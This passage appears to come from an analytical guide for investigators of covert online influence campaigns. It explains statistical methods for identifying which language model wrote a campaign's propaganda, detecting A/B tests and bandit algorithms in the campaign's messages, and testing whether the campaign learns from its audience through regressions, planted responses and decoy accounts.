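Language models tend to make fewer edits to AI-written text than to human writing, and the researchers used this tendency to try to identify the model. They had seven candidate models rewrite every article and measured how much each article changed. Three Llama 3 models, which Recorded Future had already suspected, changed the propaganda less than the ordinary news. But so did Mistral and a model based on it, and Mistral showed the largest difference. The method therefore narrowed down the candidates but did not identify the model. It took an average of 95.5 hours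 of computing on a specialised chip for each candidate.

Icard and colleagues pooled a year of articles and didn't look for changes over time. An investigator could extend their approach by sorting the leaks by date. If the instruction to condemn Ukraine's president appeared only in leaks from March onwards, for example, the operator probably added it around then. Repeating the rewriting test on each month's articles might also reveal when the operator switched to another family of models, if the investigator had ordinary news from the same months for comparison.

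Such a timeline would have gaps, because leaks are accidental and the researchers could collect articles only from sites that were still online. They also relied on a single language model to find the leaks and didn't measure its accuracy against human judgements.

The ten-point checklist contains political instructions but nothing about how readers responded to earlier articles. A leaked prompt that included earlier messages and their like counts would be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop than any statistical test of the campaign's wording.

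## Recognising A/B tests in a campaign's messages

Investigators may be able to spot an operator testing different messages before the campaign's overall behaviour changes. The standard method is an A/B test, which assigns versions of a message at random and compares the responses. In the hypothetical campaign, software would choose the cost or fairness framing at random, with equal odds, for each of the 1,000 daily replies. After enough replies, the operator would keep the framing that drew more favourable answers.

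### Tests and ordinary variety

Two hundred independent people would also use both the cost and fairness arguments, but they would choose between them to suit the conversation. Someone answering a complaint about a bill would usually talk about cost. A campaign that chooses by coin flip would argue from fairness in about half its answers to such complaints, even where that argument fits badly.

Random variation in wording doesn't prove that anyone is running a test. Spammers have long used templates, filling gaps in a fixed text with phrases that software draws at random from a list, to keep spam filters from detecting repeated messages. The choice of phrase doesn't depend on the recipient, but the spammer may never compare the phrases' results.

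A test is usually tidier. Its messages make the same claim and are alike in length, tone and call to action, but differ in one feature. The versions start and stop together and appear in planned proportions, often equal ones. Afterwards one version becomes much more common, whereas a spammer's phrases simply keep rotating. (That growth doesn't yet show that the audience's responses caused it.)

Investigators can check the proportions precisely. If a coin flip decides the framing of 13,500 replies, the share that use the fairness framing will fall within 0.8 percentage points of 50% about 95% of the time. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 7,000 to 6,500 only about once in 60,000 attempts, although that split looks nearly even. Companies run the same check on their own experiments and call it a sample ratio mismatch test, as *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled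 Experiments* (2022) explains.

An uneven split is only weak evidence against a test, because randomisation can fail in real experiments. The Upworthy Archive (2024), a collection of tests run by the US media site Upworthy, reports that 22% of its experiments may not have been properly randomised. Social media moderators may also remove more replies of one kind than of the other.

The operator might instead flip the coin once per account, so that each account always uses one framing. The investigator then has 200 coin flips to examine, however many replies the accounts post. A count of 86 to 114 accounts using the fairness framing would be consistent with a fair coin.

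### Fixed tests, bandits and free rewriting

In a fixed A/B test, the operator keeps the split constant until the test ends, then switches to the winner. A bandit algorithm starts sending the better version more often after the first batch, but keeps trying the other one. The table shows the fairness framing's share of replies under each method. It assumes success rates of 4% for the cost framing and 5% for the fairness framing, daily responses that match those rates exactly, and a bandit that uses Thompson sampling and updates once a day.

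| Day | Fixed A/B test | Bandit algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 78% |
| 3 | 50% | 85% |
| 5 | 50% | 91% |
| 14 | 50% | 97% |
| 15 | 100% | 97% |

Real responses would be noisier. After the first day, the cost framing would be ahead about one time in five, and the bandit would favour it until more responses came in. An early reversal therefore doesn't rule out a bandit.

A bandit is harder to recognise if the investigator starts watching late. Someone who began in the second week would see the fairness framing in almost every reply and the cost framing in 30 to 60 replies a day, which could look like ordinary variety. The investigator should check where the cost replies appear. If they appear under every kind of post, they may be the bandit's continued trials. If they appear mainly under complaints about bills, a person or program is probably choosing them to suit the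 post.

Some bandits learn separately for each kind of audience, so they might come to use mostly cost arguments with renters and fairness arguments with homeowners. The framing would then depend on the recipient across the whole campaign, as it does in ordinary conversation. But among renters alone, those who still receive fairness arguments should look randomly chosen.

Labelling errors can make a fixed test look like a bandit. Suppose the investigator's software mislabels 10% of replies of each kind. When the operator of a fixed test switches entirely to the fairness framing, the measured share of fairness replies will rise only to 90%, as if a bandit were still trying the cost framing. Reading a sample of the replies labelled as cost would show whether they use that framing.

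A/B tests are hardest to recognise when an operator shows a model the past results and lets it rewrite messages freely, because there may be no separate versions to count, only a gradual change in tone or emphasis. If the operator uses two prompts, one warm and one neutral, and a scorer rates the warmth of every reply, a histogram of the ratings may show two humps. But two equally common, bell-shaped groups with the same spread produce two humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Otherwise they merge into one, and the investigator can't tell from the histogram whether there were two prompts or one.

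Some experiments also vary things readers never see. The Zurich researchers, for example, varied the model's training and the information it had about the poster.

### Finding the versions

Finding a test starts with grouping messages that make the same claim. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, did this with political emails during the 2012 US elections. It asked readers to forward the emails they received, and more than 600 people took part. Its software compared each new email with those already collected, giving rare words more weight than common ones. If an email wasn't similar enough to any known version, the software treated it as a new version.

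Word matching works well for emails that share most of their text. When a language model has written each reply from scratch, an investigator would do better to compare the replies by meaning, or to have another model summarise each reply's claim in a sentence and then group the summaries.

Grouping messages by claim can miss tests that compare opposite claims. IntelEye's alleged posts for and against Netanyahu would fall into separate groups, and neither group alone would reveal a test. The investigator should also check whether any of the groups rise and fall together.

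Within each group, the investigator records features such as framing, tone, length and call to action, and looks for one that varies while the others stay much the same. The others will rarely stay exactly the same. For example, a model told to argue from fairness may also write longer replies than one told to argue from cost, so it helps to compare replies of similar length.

The next step is to test whether the feature depends on the audience. Suppose the campaign sends 500 replies to homeowners and 500 to renters, and uses the cost framing in 240 of the replies to homeowners and 260 of the replies to renters. A chi-squared test compares these counts with the 250 expected in each group if the framing didn't depend on the recipient. It gives a p-value of 0.21, so chance could easily explain the difference. If the counts were 150 and 350, chance could not plausibly explain the difference,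 and the campaign would probably be tailoring its arguments.

A p-value of 0.21 doesn't prove that the choice was random. With 500 replies to each group, the true gap between renters and homeowners could still be as large as 10 percentage points. The investigator needs more replies, or several other comparisons that also find no dependence, such as between regions or between people who already agree and people who don't.

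The same test applies to time. If two employees with different tastes worked different shifts, the framing would depend on the hour, whereas with a coin flip each framing's share would be about the same in the morning as at night. Finally, the investigator plots each version's share by day and looks for the patterns in the table.

ProPublica's project shows how this can go wrong. Its software used traits such as age, income, state and signs of past donations to try to predict which version of an email each reader received. ProPublica's *Message Machine Starts Providing Answers* originally reported that the Obama campaign had targeted one email by age. The campaign's director of digital analytics then said the email had gone to random segments, and ProPublica withdrew the passage. The software accepted a model only if its F score, a measure of accuracy, exceeded 0.90, which is a demanding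 standard. But when a program tries several traits on thousands of versions, with few readers for each, some trait will probably seem to explain a random split. An investigator could reduce the risk by testing the supposed rule on the campaign's next mailing.

### How many replies a test takes

The formula used earlier to measure changes in a campaign also explains why the operator needs about 6,700 replies with each framing. This time p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two framings, 4% and 5%:

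n = 7.85 × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.05 − 0.04)² = 7.85 × 0.0859 / 0.0001 ≈ 6,700

The whole test therefore takes about 13,500 replies. The table shows how this number changes with the size of the difference, assuming the cost framing succeeds 4% of the time.

| Success rate of the fairness framing | Replies needed with each framing | Length of the test at 1,000 replies a day |
|---|---|---|
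| 4.5% | 25,500 | 51 days |
| 5% | 6,700 | 13 to 14 days |
| 6% | 1,860 | 4 days |
| 8% | 550 | 1 day |

Tests take longer when few people respond. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) used Facebook's testing tool to compare ten banners before its study of social media comments. The share of people reached who clicked ranged from 0.12% for the worst banner to 0.25% for the best. To detect even this twofold difference reliably, an operator would have to show each of those two banners to about 17,000 people.

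The investigator needs far fewer messages than the operator, because anyone who reads a reply can see its framing, while the response the operator is measuring comes only 4% or 5% of the time. Suppose an investigator collects a random tenth of the 13,500 replies, and half of them went to homeowners and half to renters. Those 1,350 replies would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 8 percentage points in how often the two groups received the cost framing.

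Testing two features at once leaves an even clearer trace. Action Network's *What is email testing?*, a help page from a nonprofit that provides organising tools for activists, explains that two subject lines and two email bodies produce four variations. In the hypothetical campaign, the operator could combine the two framings with a warm and a neutral tone. Comparing any two of the four combinations as reliably as before would take about 27,000 replies, though the original 13,500 would be enough to compare the framings overall. In ordinary writing, arguments about fairness might well be angrier than arguments about cost, so finding all four combinations in equal numbers would be surprising unless someone had planned it.

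An operator can make a test less visible, but this usually makes it slower or less reliable. Using the fairness framing in only 10% of replies would avoid a suspiciously even split, but the test would then need about 40,600 replies and take nearly six weeks. Stopping after one day and choosing whichever framing is ahead would leave very little to find, but would pick the worse one about one time in five. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) explains that even professionals misread such results, so some operators may stop early without realising the risk.

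The easiest way to hide a test is to run it somewhere else, such as on a survey panel or through ordinary advertisements. The covert accounts would then post only the winning message, so outsiders would find no experiment in their replies.

### Tests that outsiders have found

Researchers have been finding other people's experiments for years, mostly where the tester made little effort to hide them. Tests are easiest to find when a website sends their design to every visitor. Optimizely's testing software did this by listing a site's experiments in code that the visitor's browser ran. Reisman's *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* searched for this code in a January 2016 crawl of the 100,000 most popular websites. It found the code on 3,306 of them, listing about 51,471 experiments with an average of 2.4 variations each. Seventeen news sites had tested headlines, which is probably an undercount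 because sites such as *The New York Times* used their own testing code. Jiang, Martin and Wilson published another audit of live tests, *Who's the guinea pig?*, in 2019.

Even that list included entries that were not real tests, because some developers had used the testing tool to repair their sites. These "experiments" had titles such as "#Bugfix". A covert campaign publishes no such list, so an investigator has to infer a test from the messages alone.

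*How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021) describes a program that copied the newspaper's homepage every five minutes for three weeks. About 29% of articles appeared under more than one headline, and one had eight. Some of the changes were corrections or updates to a developing story, but these usually replace the old headline for good. During a test, the headlines alternated repeatedly within half an hour. This matches the newspaper's own account of its method, which is to show each of two headlines to half the readers for about half an hour and then keep the more popular one.

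Frequent collection made that distinction possible. A half-hour test covers about six of the program's visits. If each visit is equally likely to record either headline, all six will record the same one only about 3% of the time. A program that visited once an hour would have recorded at most one of the two headlines during the test, and might have mistaken the later switch for an edit. An investigator who collects a campaign's replies only once a week could miss a short test.

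*LOLA* (2024) proposes running headline tests with an algorithm that uses a language model. It draws on 17,681 tests from Upworthy's archive, with 277 million impressions and 3.7 million clicks in total, or about 15,700 impressions and 210 clicks per test. A system of this kind lets an operator start from a model's predictions of which message will win. If the operator does so, the campaign may never split its audience evenly between messages, even on the first day.

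Researchers need several inboxes to detect A/B tests in email, because each recipient normally gets only one version. ProPublica's readers forwarded more than 30,000 emails, which software sorted into over 2,000 mailings with more than 4,000 variations. A larger study, *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), gathered more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 senders during the 2020 US elections. By collecting emails from different places in the United States, the researchers showed that senders used A/B tests to refine tactics such as clickbait subject lines. Investigators could adapt this method to covert direct-message campaigns by asking volunteers to share what they receive.

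Advertising archives are harder to interpret. Hotham, who researched online campaigning during the 2019 British general election, found 15 versions of a Liberal Democrat advertisement in Facebook's public Ad Library. They carried the same message with different pictures of the party's leader, Jo Swinson, and reached 128,000 people in total. The party then dropped ten versions and kept five. That looks very much like a test followed by a choice, although the archive doesn't give the click rates that would have guided it.

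The 15 versions reached different mixes of men and women, so a check that the version didn't depend on the audience would have failed. But the party hadn't necessarily aimed them at different people, because Facebook's software helps decide who sees an advertisement. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), researchers bought political advertisements and found that the software skewed who saw which ones. The archive doesn't contain enough detail to separate the two causes. As *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) points out, it may report that an advertiser targeted two interests and ran two advertisements without showing which interest went with which advertisement.

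Replies are easier to study in this respect because the operator chooses whom to answer. The platform still affects who sees each reply, so an investigator should test whether the framing depends on the post being answered, and ignore who later saw or liked the reply.

Near-identical advertisements are often copies. Pai (2026), in *Creative Testing for Static Ads*, a guide from a company that sells design software, counted 191 sets of similar advertisements among 1,402 in Meta's archive. In 116 of the sets, the text and headline were the same throughout, so each set was probably one advertisement aimed at several audiences, unless the pictures differed. The other 75 sets varied the wording. The searches covered a few commercial subjects, such as skincare and mattresses, so the proportions may not hold for political advertisements, but duplicates are common there too. *The direct democracy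 paradox* (2025) started with 34,559 Swiss political advertisements and kept 13,324 after removing those with blank or repeated text.

Pai also found that advertisements with near-identical versions tended to be newer than those without. On Meta, 40% of advertisements with such versions had been running for more than 90 days, compared with 51% of the others. This is probably because advertisers switch off the losing versions, which then disappear from the archive if they aren't political. An old advertisement with no near-identical versions in the archive may therefore have won an earlier test.

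### Lawful campaigns

Most tests an investigator finds will belong to organisations with nothing to hide. Tactical Tech's *A/B Testing* says testing has become standard practice in political campaigns, for everything from email subject lines to phone calls. The Obama campaign's email director told the US radio network NPR in *Bill Wants to Meet You* (2015) that in 2012 the campaign tried 12 to 18 variations of nearly every email on some subscribers before writing to the rest. Commercial tests are even more common. A marketing researcher quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Facebook is still experimenting on you in really strange ways, research claims* estimates that the typical Facebook user is unknowingly part of about ten experiments.

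Finding an A/B test gives an investigator almost no evidence about whether a group of accounts is deceptive, because a political party and a covert network that tested the same two framings could leave exactly the same pattern. If the investigator has other evidence of deception, such as invented identities, a test is much more informative because it suggests that the operator is comparing messages and may be using the results to choose later ones.

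A volunteer campaign can be particularly misleading. Suppose a charity gives its supporters an app that suggests one of two texts at random, then drops the less successful text after two weeks. The supporters' accounts would post similar messages at similar times, with equal numbers of each version and no regard for context, before one version took over. These would all be genuine signs of a test, even though the accounts belong to real people.

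Lawful tests also give investigators examples with known answers. An investigator could try a detection method on the headlines in Upworthy's archive, hiding the records of which ones belonged to the same test and counting how many tests the method recovers. Human editors wrote those headlines, and they are shorter than most replies, so a good score wouldn't guarantee success on messages written by a language model. But a method that failed on the headlines would be unlikely to find a test in a covert campaign whose model rewords every message.

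## Testing whether the changes follow the audience's responses

An A/B test alone doesn't show that a campaign is learning, because the operator may ignore the result. An investigator also has to show that the campaign's messages shift toward whatever drew better responses, and that different responses would have changed them in a different way. Public data can often settle the first point, but the second usually requires an experiment.

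### Comparing each change with the responses before it

The usual tool is a regression, which estimates how much one quantity tends to change when another is higher. For the hypothetical campaign, let s_t be the fairness framing's share of replies on day t. Let a_t be its response advantage, which is its success rate that day minus the cost framing's. The investigator fits

s_(t+1) − s_t = α + β a_t + γ x_t + e_t

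The controls, x_t, are other things that might change the share, and γ stands for their effects. The constant α is the expected change when a_t and x_t are zero, and e_t is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The most important number is β, which should be close to zero if the campaign ignores responses. If β is 10, a framing that did one percentage point better today tends to gain ten points of share by tomorrow.

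Useful controls include the framing's current share (a framing at 97% has little room to grow), the day of the week and the release dates of new AI models. The investigator should also control for the change in the fairness share among ordinary users replying to the same posts, because news can make an argument more common and more popular at the same time.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, reports a regression of this kind on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. It predicted how many outraged tweets a person would post from the likes and shares their outraged tweets had received the day before. The regression controlled for how often the person tweeted, their number of followers, and the past week's outrage and the feedback on it. It also controlled for feedback on all their other tweets, because people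 tweet more of everything when they get more feedback. An investigator needs the same control if a campaign posts more the day after its posts do well.

The investigator then runs a placebo test, replacing a_t with the response advantage from a later day, which can't have caused the earlier change. If later responses predict the change as well as earlier ones do, something else probably explains both the responses and the change, such as a long-running news story that favours the fairness argument.

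The placebo test works properly only with nearly complete data. A more effective framing will tend to do well again the next week, so later responses contain information about earlier responses that the investigator missed. With a 10% sample, a campaign that was learning could fail the test.

The most useful days are those on which the worse framing happens to get the better response. With 500 replies for each framing, the cost framing does so by chance about one day in five. A client's orders or a news story would be very unlikely to make the campaign repeatedly shift toward cost after such days, then shift back once the other framing does better again.

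Investigators can check their method on simulated campaigns before using it on a real one. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) used a Granger test to study whether likes affect how soon people post again. The test checks whether the history of one quantity improves predictions of another beyond what the second quantity's own history provides. They first ran it on simulated users, only some of whom learned from likes, and adjusted how much history it used until it reliably detected only the learners. A shared cause can still produce a positive result when neither quantity affects the other, so the test needs the same controls as the regression.

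### Counting the campaign's choices

A daily regression is of little use if the operator runs fixed tests, because each framing's share stays at 50% for two weeks and then changes once. The investigator can instead make one prediction per test, recording before it ends which framing is drawing better responses and then checking whether the campaign adopts that framing.

With a random 10% sample of the 13,500 replies in a two-week test, the investigator would have 675 replies with each framing. On average, 27 of the cost replies and about 34 of the fairness replies would have drawn favourable answers. The standard deviation of the difference is √(675 × 0.0859), or about 7.6, where 0.0859 is 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95, as before. The expected lead of 6.75 is therefore only 0.89 standard deviations, and the better framing will be ahead in the sample about 81% of the time.

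The operator, who has all 13,500 replies, will pick the better framing more than 99% of the time. If the campaign follows responses, the investigator's prediction should therefore match its choice about 81% of the time. If its choices have nothing to do with responses, the match rate should be 50%. To have an 80% chance of telling these apart with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of choices the investigator needs is approximately

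n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.81 × 0.19)) / (0.81 − 0.5)]² = (1.152 / 0.31)² ≈ 14

This formula treats the number of matches as if it could be a fraction, but it must be a whole number. Calculated exactly, the chance of success with 14 choices, of which at least 11 must match, is only 73%. With 16 choices, 12 matches are enough and the chance is 83%. At two weeks per test, 14 choices take 28 weeks and 16 take 32, so an election could easily be over before the investigator has an answer.

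Complete data makes the wait much shorter. An investigator who sees every public response has the same counts as the operator and should be able to predict nearly every choice. Five tests take ten weeks, and the probability of predicting all five correctly by chance is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. If one prediction is wrong, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 6/32, or 0.19. The investigator would then need seven matches out of eight, which takes 16 weeks.

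Running several tests on the same replies also helps the operator. An operator who independently varies framing, tone, length and call to action in every reply gets four results from each batch of 13,500 replies.

| Data | Choices | Matches needed | One test at a time | Four features at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public responses | 5 | 5 | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10% sample | 16 | 12 | 32 weeks | 8 weeks |

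Dividing the replies among four disputes wouldn't save time. Each dispute would get 250 replies a day, so each test would take nearly eight weeks.

Bigger differences between framings save more time than anything else. If fairness replies succeeded 8% of the time, the operator could finish a test in little more than a day. An investigator with a 10% sample would still identify the winning framing about 81% of the time, because the operator's smaller test would offset the clearer difference. Sixteen choices would then take about 18 days.

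All these calculations assume that an operator who ignores responses picks the winner half the time, but an experienced campaigner may do better by intuition. Someone who guesses right 65% of the time without seeing any results would get five out of five about 12% of the time. The investigator can reduce this problem by focusing on tests with surprising winners, but can't remove it without controlling the responses.

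### Separating selection from rewriting

Counting choices also requires the investigator to sort messages into versions. If a model also rewrites the messages, some of the change happens within each version. The Price equation separates this change from the change in how often each version is chosen. Frank (2012) derives the equation for living populations in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, but notes that it applies to any two sets whose members the analyst can link.

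Suppose the investigator sorts this week's messages into groups. Group i makes up a share q_i of the messages and has an average score z_i on some feature, such as warmth. Next week, a share q_i′ of the messages descends from group i, and those messages have an average score z_i′. The change in the campaign's average score is

Δz̄ = Σ q_i′ z_i′ − Σ q_i z_i

Subtracting and adding Σ q_i′ z_i leaves the total unchanged and gives

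Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (z_i′ − z_i)

The first sum is the selection term, the change that comes from some groups growing relative to others. The second covers everything else, including rewriting.

Suppose half the messages belong to a cool group that scores 2 for warmth and half to a warm group that scores 6, for an average of 4. The next week, the warm group has grown to 70% and still scores 6, while the cool group has shrunk to 30% and now scores 3. The new average is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.1, a rise of 1.1. Selection accounts for −0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 0.8 of that rise, and rewriting for 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

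"Selection" here means only that some messages spread more than others, whatever the reason. The term would be 0.8 whether the warm messages spread because readers liked them or because a client ordered more of them. Some critics dismiss the equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is an identity but argues that restating a quantity can reveal useful structure.

To use it as evidence of learning, the investigator has to bring in the responses. Let w_i be the number of next week's messages that descend from each of this week's messages in group i. The selection term then equals Cov(w, z) / w̄, the covariance between growth and warmth divided by average growth. If r_i is the group's response rate, the investigator can fit w_i = c + b r_i + u_i and split the term again:

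Cov(w, z) / w̄ = b Cov(r, z) / w̄ + Cov(u, z) / w̄

The first term on the right is growth that follows the audience's responses, and the second is growth that the responses don't explain. Separating the two requires many groups, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

The selection term can entirely miss a change made by updating a model's weights. If an operator fine-tunes a model on well-liked replies and every group becomes warmer, the whole change appears in the rewriting term, even though the audience caused it. The result also depends on how the investigator links new messages to old ones, which is partly guesswork when a model writes every reply from scratch. A large rewriting term is therefore a reason to examine the wording more closely, and isn't evidence against learning.

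### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Other researchers have started from an account's behaviour and asked what reward would explain it. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds the behaviour that earns it. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) applied the method to Russian trolls, who ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election.

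The researchers split each account's history into steps. At each step, other users had reposted the account's content, replied to or mentioned the account, or done nothing. The account then posted something new, reposted someone else, replied, or stayed silent. For each of the 12 combinations of response and action, the method estimated how rewarding the account seemed to find that action after that response. A classifier that used only these 12 numbers separated 342 trolls from 1,981 other users with an AUC of 0.89. It caught about 80% of the trolls and wrongly flagged about 17% of the others.

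The trolls stood out largely because feedback seemed to matter less to them. They kept posting original material however others reacted, while ordinary users appeared to care more about being reposted. A campaign that learns from its audience might therefore look more like a group of ordinary users. The method also considered only the type of each action, not its content, so it couldn't have detected a troll who switched arguments because of readers' replies. The data covered only one operation and one election. *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022) describes a later classifier that also uses sequences of actions and feedback without using any text.

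Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for one fixed pattern of behaviour, so it suits an account that has stopped learning better than one that is still changing. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) describes a way to recover how an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. *IBCB* (2024) extends this method to agents that update in batches and whose rewards the observer can't see, which is close to an investigator's situation. But IBCB assumes that the agent runs a bandit algorithm, so a good fit wouldn't prove that the agent does.

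Economists face a similar problem with advertisers that use software to bid for space beside search results. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) tried to infer how much a click was worth to each advertiser, which only the advertiser knows. They assumed the bidders had low regret. Regret is the gap between what a bidder earned and what it would have earned by using the best single bid throughout. For each advertisement, the researchers looked for the click value that gave the observed bids the lowest regret.

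Researchers examined a week of bids from nine accounts on Microsoft's search engine Bing that changed their bids as often as several times an hour. In each account, about 30% of the advertisements had almost no regret, and the regret of the rest was spread fairly evenly up to 40% of the best possible earnings. The researchers called this distribution the algorithm's "statistical footprint" and interpreted the high-regret advertisements as ones the algorithm was still learning to bid on.

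An investigator can also calculate a campaign's regret. If the hypothetical campaign splits its replies evenly for two weeks, it succeeds 4.5% of the time when it could have succeeded 5% of the time, a regret of 0.5 percentage points. With the bandit algorithm described earlier, the regret over the same two weeks is about 0.1 points. But a campaign could have zero regret without learning anything if the client ordered the fairness framing on the first day. Regret that starts high and falls is better evidence of learning, especially if this happens in several disputes where different framings work best.

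People's regret can also fall as they learn. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) assigned click values to 120 people and had them bid in simulated auctions for 25 minutes. Regret fell over the session, and the regret-based method recovered the assigned values at least as accurately as older methods that assume bidders have already settled on their best strategies. But its errors were large for players with low click values, who kept bidding too much and lost more than half of what they could have earned. Players with the highest values lost less than 6%. High regret may therefore come from an operator who pays attention to the results but responds stubbornly or clumsily.

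*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes how regulators could use regret to audit pricing software for uncompetitive behaviour without reading its code. The amount of data needed to guarantee a reliable result grows with the square of 1/α, where α is the smallest probability with which the software tries any price, so halving α quadruples the data needed. A campaign whose bandit has nearly settled on one framing would pose the same problem, because it would yield few new responses to the other.

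### Other reasons why messages follow responses

A simple test of whether posts follow audience responses could also flag a group of genuine activists, because ordinary people learn from likes too. Brady and colleagues found that when feedback on a person's outrage doubled, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. In two further experiments with 240 participants in total, people chose one of two tweets to post in each of 30 rounds, and gradually chose more of whichever kind earned more likes. Lindström and colleagues found that a learning model described the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of Instagram users. Users waited about 18% less time between posts when their recent likes were high than when they were low.

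The size of the change can help distinguish a campaign from a person. In the earlier example, a one-point advantage led the bandit to raise the fairness share from 50% to 78% overnight, far more than the small daily changes that Brady and colleagues measured. But a cautious operator could adjust as slowly as a person, so small changes don't rule out a campaign.

A better clue is whether the accounts pool what they learn. Each of the 200 accounts posts about 35 replies with each framing during a two-week test. Using only the responses it received, an account would identify the better framing only about 58% of the time. If the accounts learned separately, about 116 would move to fairness and 84 to cost. If all 200 moved to fairness, they must be drawing on more than their own results. The investigator can test for pooling by adding the responses other accounts received to the regression and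 checking whether they predict an account's next change after controlling for the responses that account received.

Ordinary users can also pick up arguments from each other. Brady and colleagues found that people expressed more outrage when their networks were more ideologically extreme, regardless of their own views. But people mostly copy what they can see, such as a popular post. A user reading a few dozen replies would not notice that one framing succeeds 5% of the time and another 4%.

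Ranking algorithms can make a campaign appear to be learning when it isn't. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) describes an experiment that gave Reddit posts a single random upvote or downvote. On average, one upvote raised a post's final score and one downvote lowered it. Because platforms use such scores to rank posts, a lucky start can bring a message more readers and then more votes.

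Suppose the campaign posts 500 replies with each framing every day. If the investigator's searches return 80% of the fairness replies and 60% of the cost replies, because the platform ranks popular replies higher, the measured fairness share will be 57% instead of 50%. It will also rise and fall with the responses, just as it would if the campaign were learning. Collecting replies from each account's own page avoids this problem. Where the platform publishes view counts, the investigator can also compare responses per view.

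Suspensions can have the same effect. If readers report the replies they dislike, the platform may remove more of the accounts that use the less popular framing. In the earlier example of 100 cost accounts and 100 fairness accounts, if the platform removed 10% of the remaining cost accounts and 5% of the remaining fairness accounts each week, the fairness share would rise to 61% in eight weeks. A placebo test wouldn't catch this error, because the audience's reactions did come first. The investigator should again track only the accounts that stayed active throughout.

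A private reward can hide a campaign that is learning. Suppose the operator picks winners by link clicks, and public likes favor the same winner only 60% of the time. Even with complete public data, the investigator would need about 150 choices to show that the campaign follows likes, which would take almost six years at two weeks per test. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) describes a similar limit for pricing software, where a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may be unable to detect that its prices are above the competitive level.

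An investigator who doesn't know which audience response the operator counts can test several public measures, but has to correct for the extra tests. With three candidates, such as likes, replies and reposts, five correct choices out of five are no longer enough. Six out of six would be, because the probability of getting them all right by chance, 1/64, is just below the corrected threshold of 0.05/3.

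### Planting responses

The clearest way to show that responses cause a campaign's changes is to alter the responses at random. An investigator can do this with planted responses, which are reactions created to see whether the campaign changes because of them. If a coin toss decides which framing gets the planted responses, the outcome of the toss can't be connected with the news or the client's wishes, and an experienced campaigner can't predict it by intuition.

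Researchers have already randomised feedback on a large scale, but in studies of ordinary users. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports experiments that added random votes to 93,019 Reddit posts and 128,316 comments, after random delays, to measure how votes influenced later voters. Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes in an online session and changed the number of likes they received halfway through. People took about 11% longer between posts when they got 0 to 9 likes per post than when they got 10 to 19. Of these, only the meme experiment shows that planted feedback changed posters' behaviour.

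In the hypothetical campaign, the investigator could toss a coin before each two-week test to choose a framing, then have cooperating accounts give it extra favourable answers. Without these extra answers, the cost framing would receive about 270 favourable answers and the fairness framing about 338. The fairness framing's lead would average 67.5, with a standard deviation of about 24. To put the cost framing ahead 95% of the time, the investigator would have to plant about 107 answers (67.5 + 1.645 × 24), or roughly eight a day.

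When the coin lands on fairness, the planted answers only widen that framing's lead. Overall, a campaign that adopts the leading framing would match the coin about 97.5% of the time, so there would be an 88% chance of a match in all five tests. Five matches would be much stronger evidence here than when the investigator only watches, because even a skilled operator who ignored the results would match the coin only half the time.

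Planting only 30 answers per test would be almost useless. The cost framing would rarely take the lead, so the campaign's choice would match the coin flip only about 53% of the time, and the investigator would need about 1,700 tests.

Bandit algorithms are much easier to test because they react to small differences in success rates. In the earlier example, 25 successes in 500 fairness replies and 20 in 500 cost replies raised the share of fairness replies to 78% on the second day. Ten more favourable answers to cost replies on the first day would lower that share to about 25%. Real daily counts vary, so the investigator would still have to repeat the experiment on new tests, but each repetition could take days instead of weeks.

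A platform could run the experiment without writing any false replies. It could wait 48 hours before displaying likes on a random half of the campaign's replies, then check whether the campaign takes 48 hours longer to react to those likes. Or it could add small random amounts to the displayed counts and test whether later messages follow the displayed counts or the true ones, which are in the platform's logs. Neither method would work if the operator measures responses by written answers or by clicks on its own website. An operator might also notice if the counts differed between two accounts, so the platform would have to show everyone the same altered counts.

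### Decoy accounts

Security researchers have long used honeypots, decoy computers that attract attackers so that defenders can watch them. Others have set up decoy profiles on social networks to attract spammers. Those decoys mostly record the contact they receive. To test whether a campaign is learning, they would also have to reply according to a plan.

Suppose the investigator creates 40 decoy accounts that post about the local dispute. Half present themselves as renters and half as homeowners. A coin toss decides which group will respond favourably to fairness arguments and which to cost arguments. If the campaign learns separately for each audience, its replies to the two groups should gradually diverge, with each group receiving more of the arguments it was assigned to favour.

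If the decoys attract 40 of the campaign's 1,000 daily replies, each group will receive 280 in two weeks. If the replies are independent, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points, such as 62% of replies to one group using the fairness framing and 50% of replies to the other. The investigator should also give the campaign time to learn before the two-week count starts.

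This design can miss a campaign that is learning. Real renters and homeowners will also be answering the campaign, and their responses may outweigh those of the 20 decoys in each group. A campaign that adapts to its audience as a whole would treat both groups alike, so it could be learning even if the test found no gap between them. An operator may also ignore responses from new accounts, which would defeat both decoys and planted likes.

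### Ethical and legal limits

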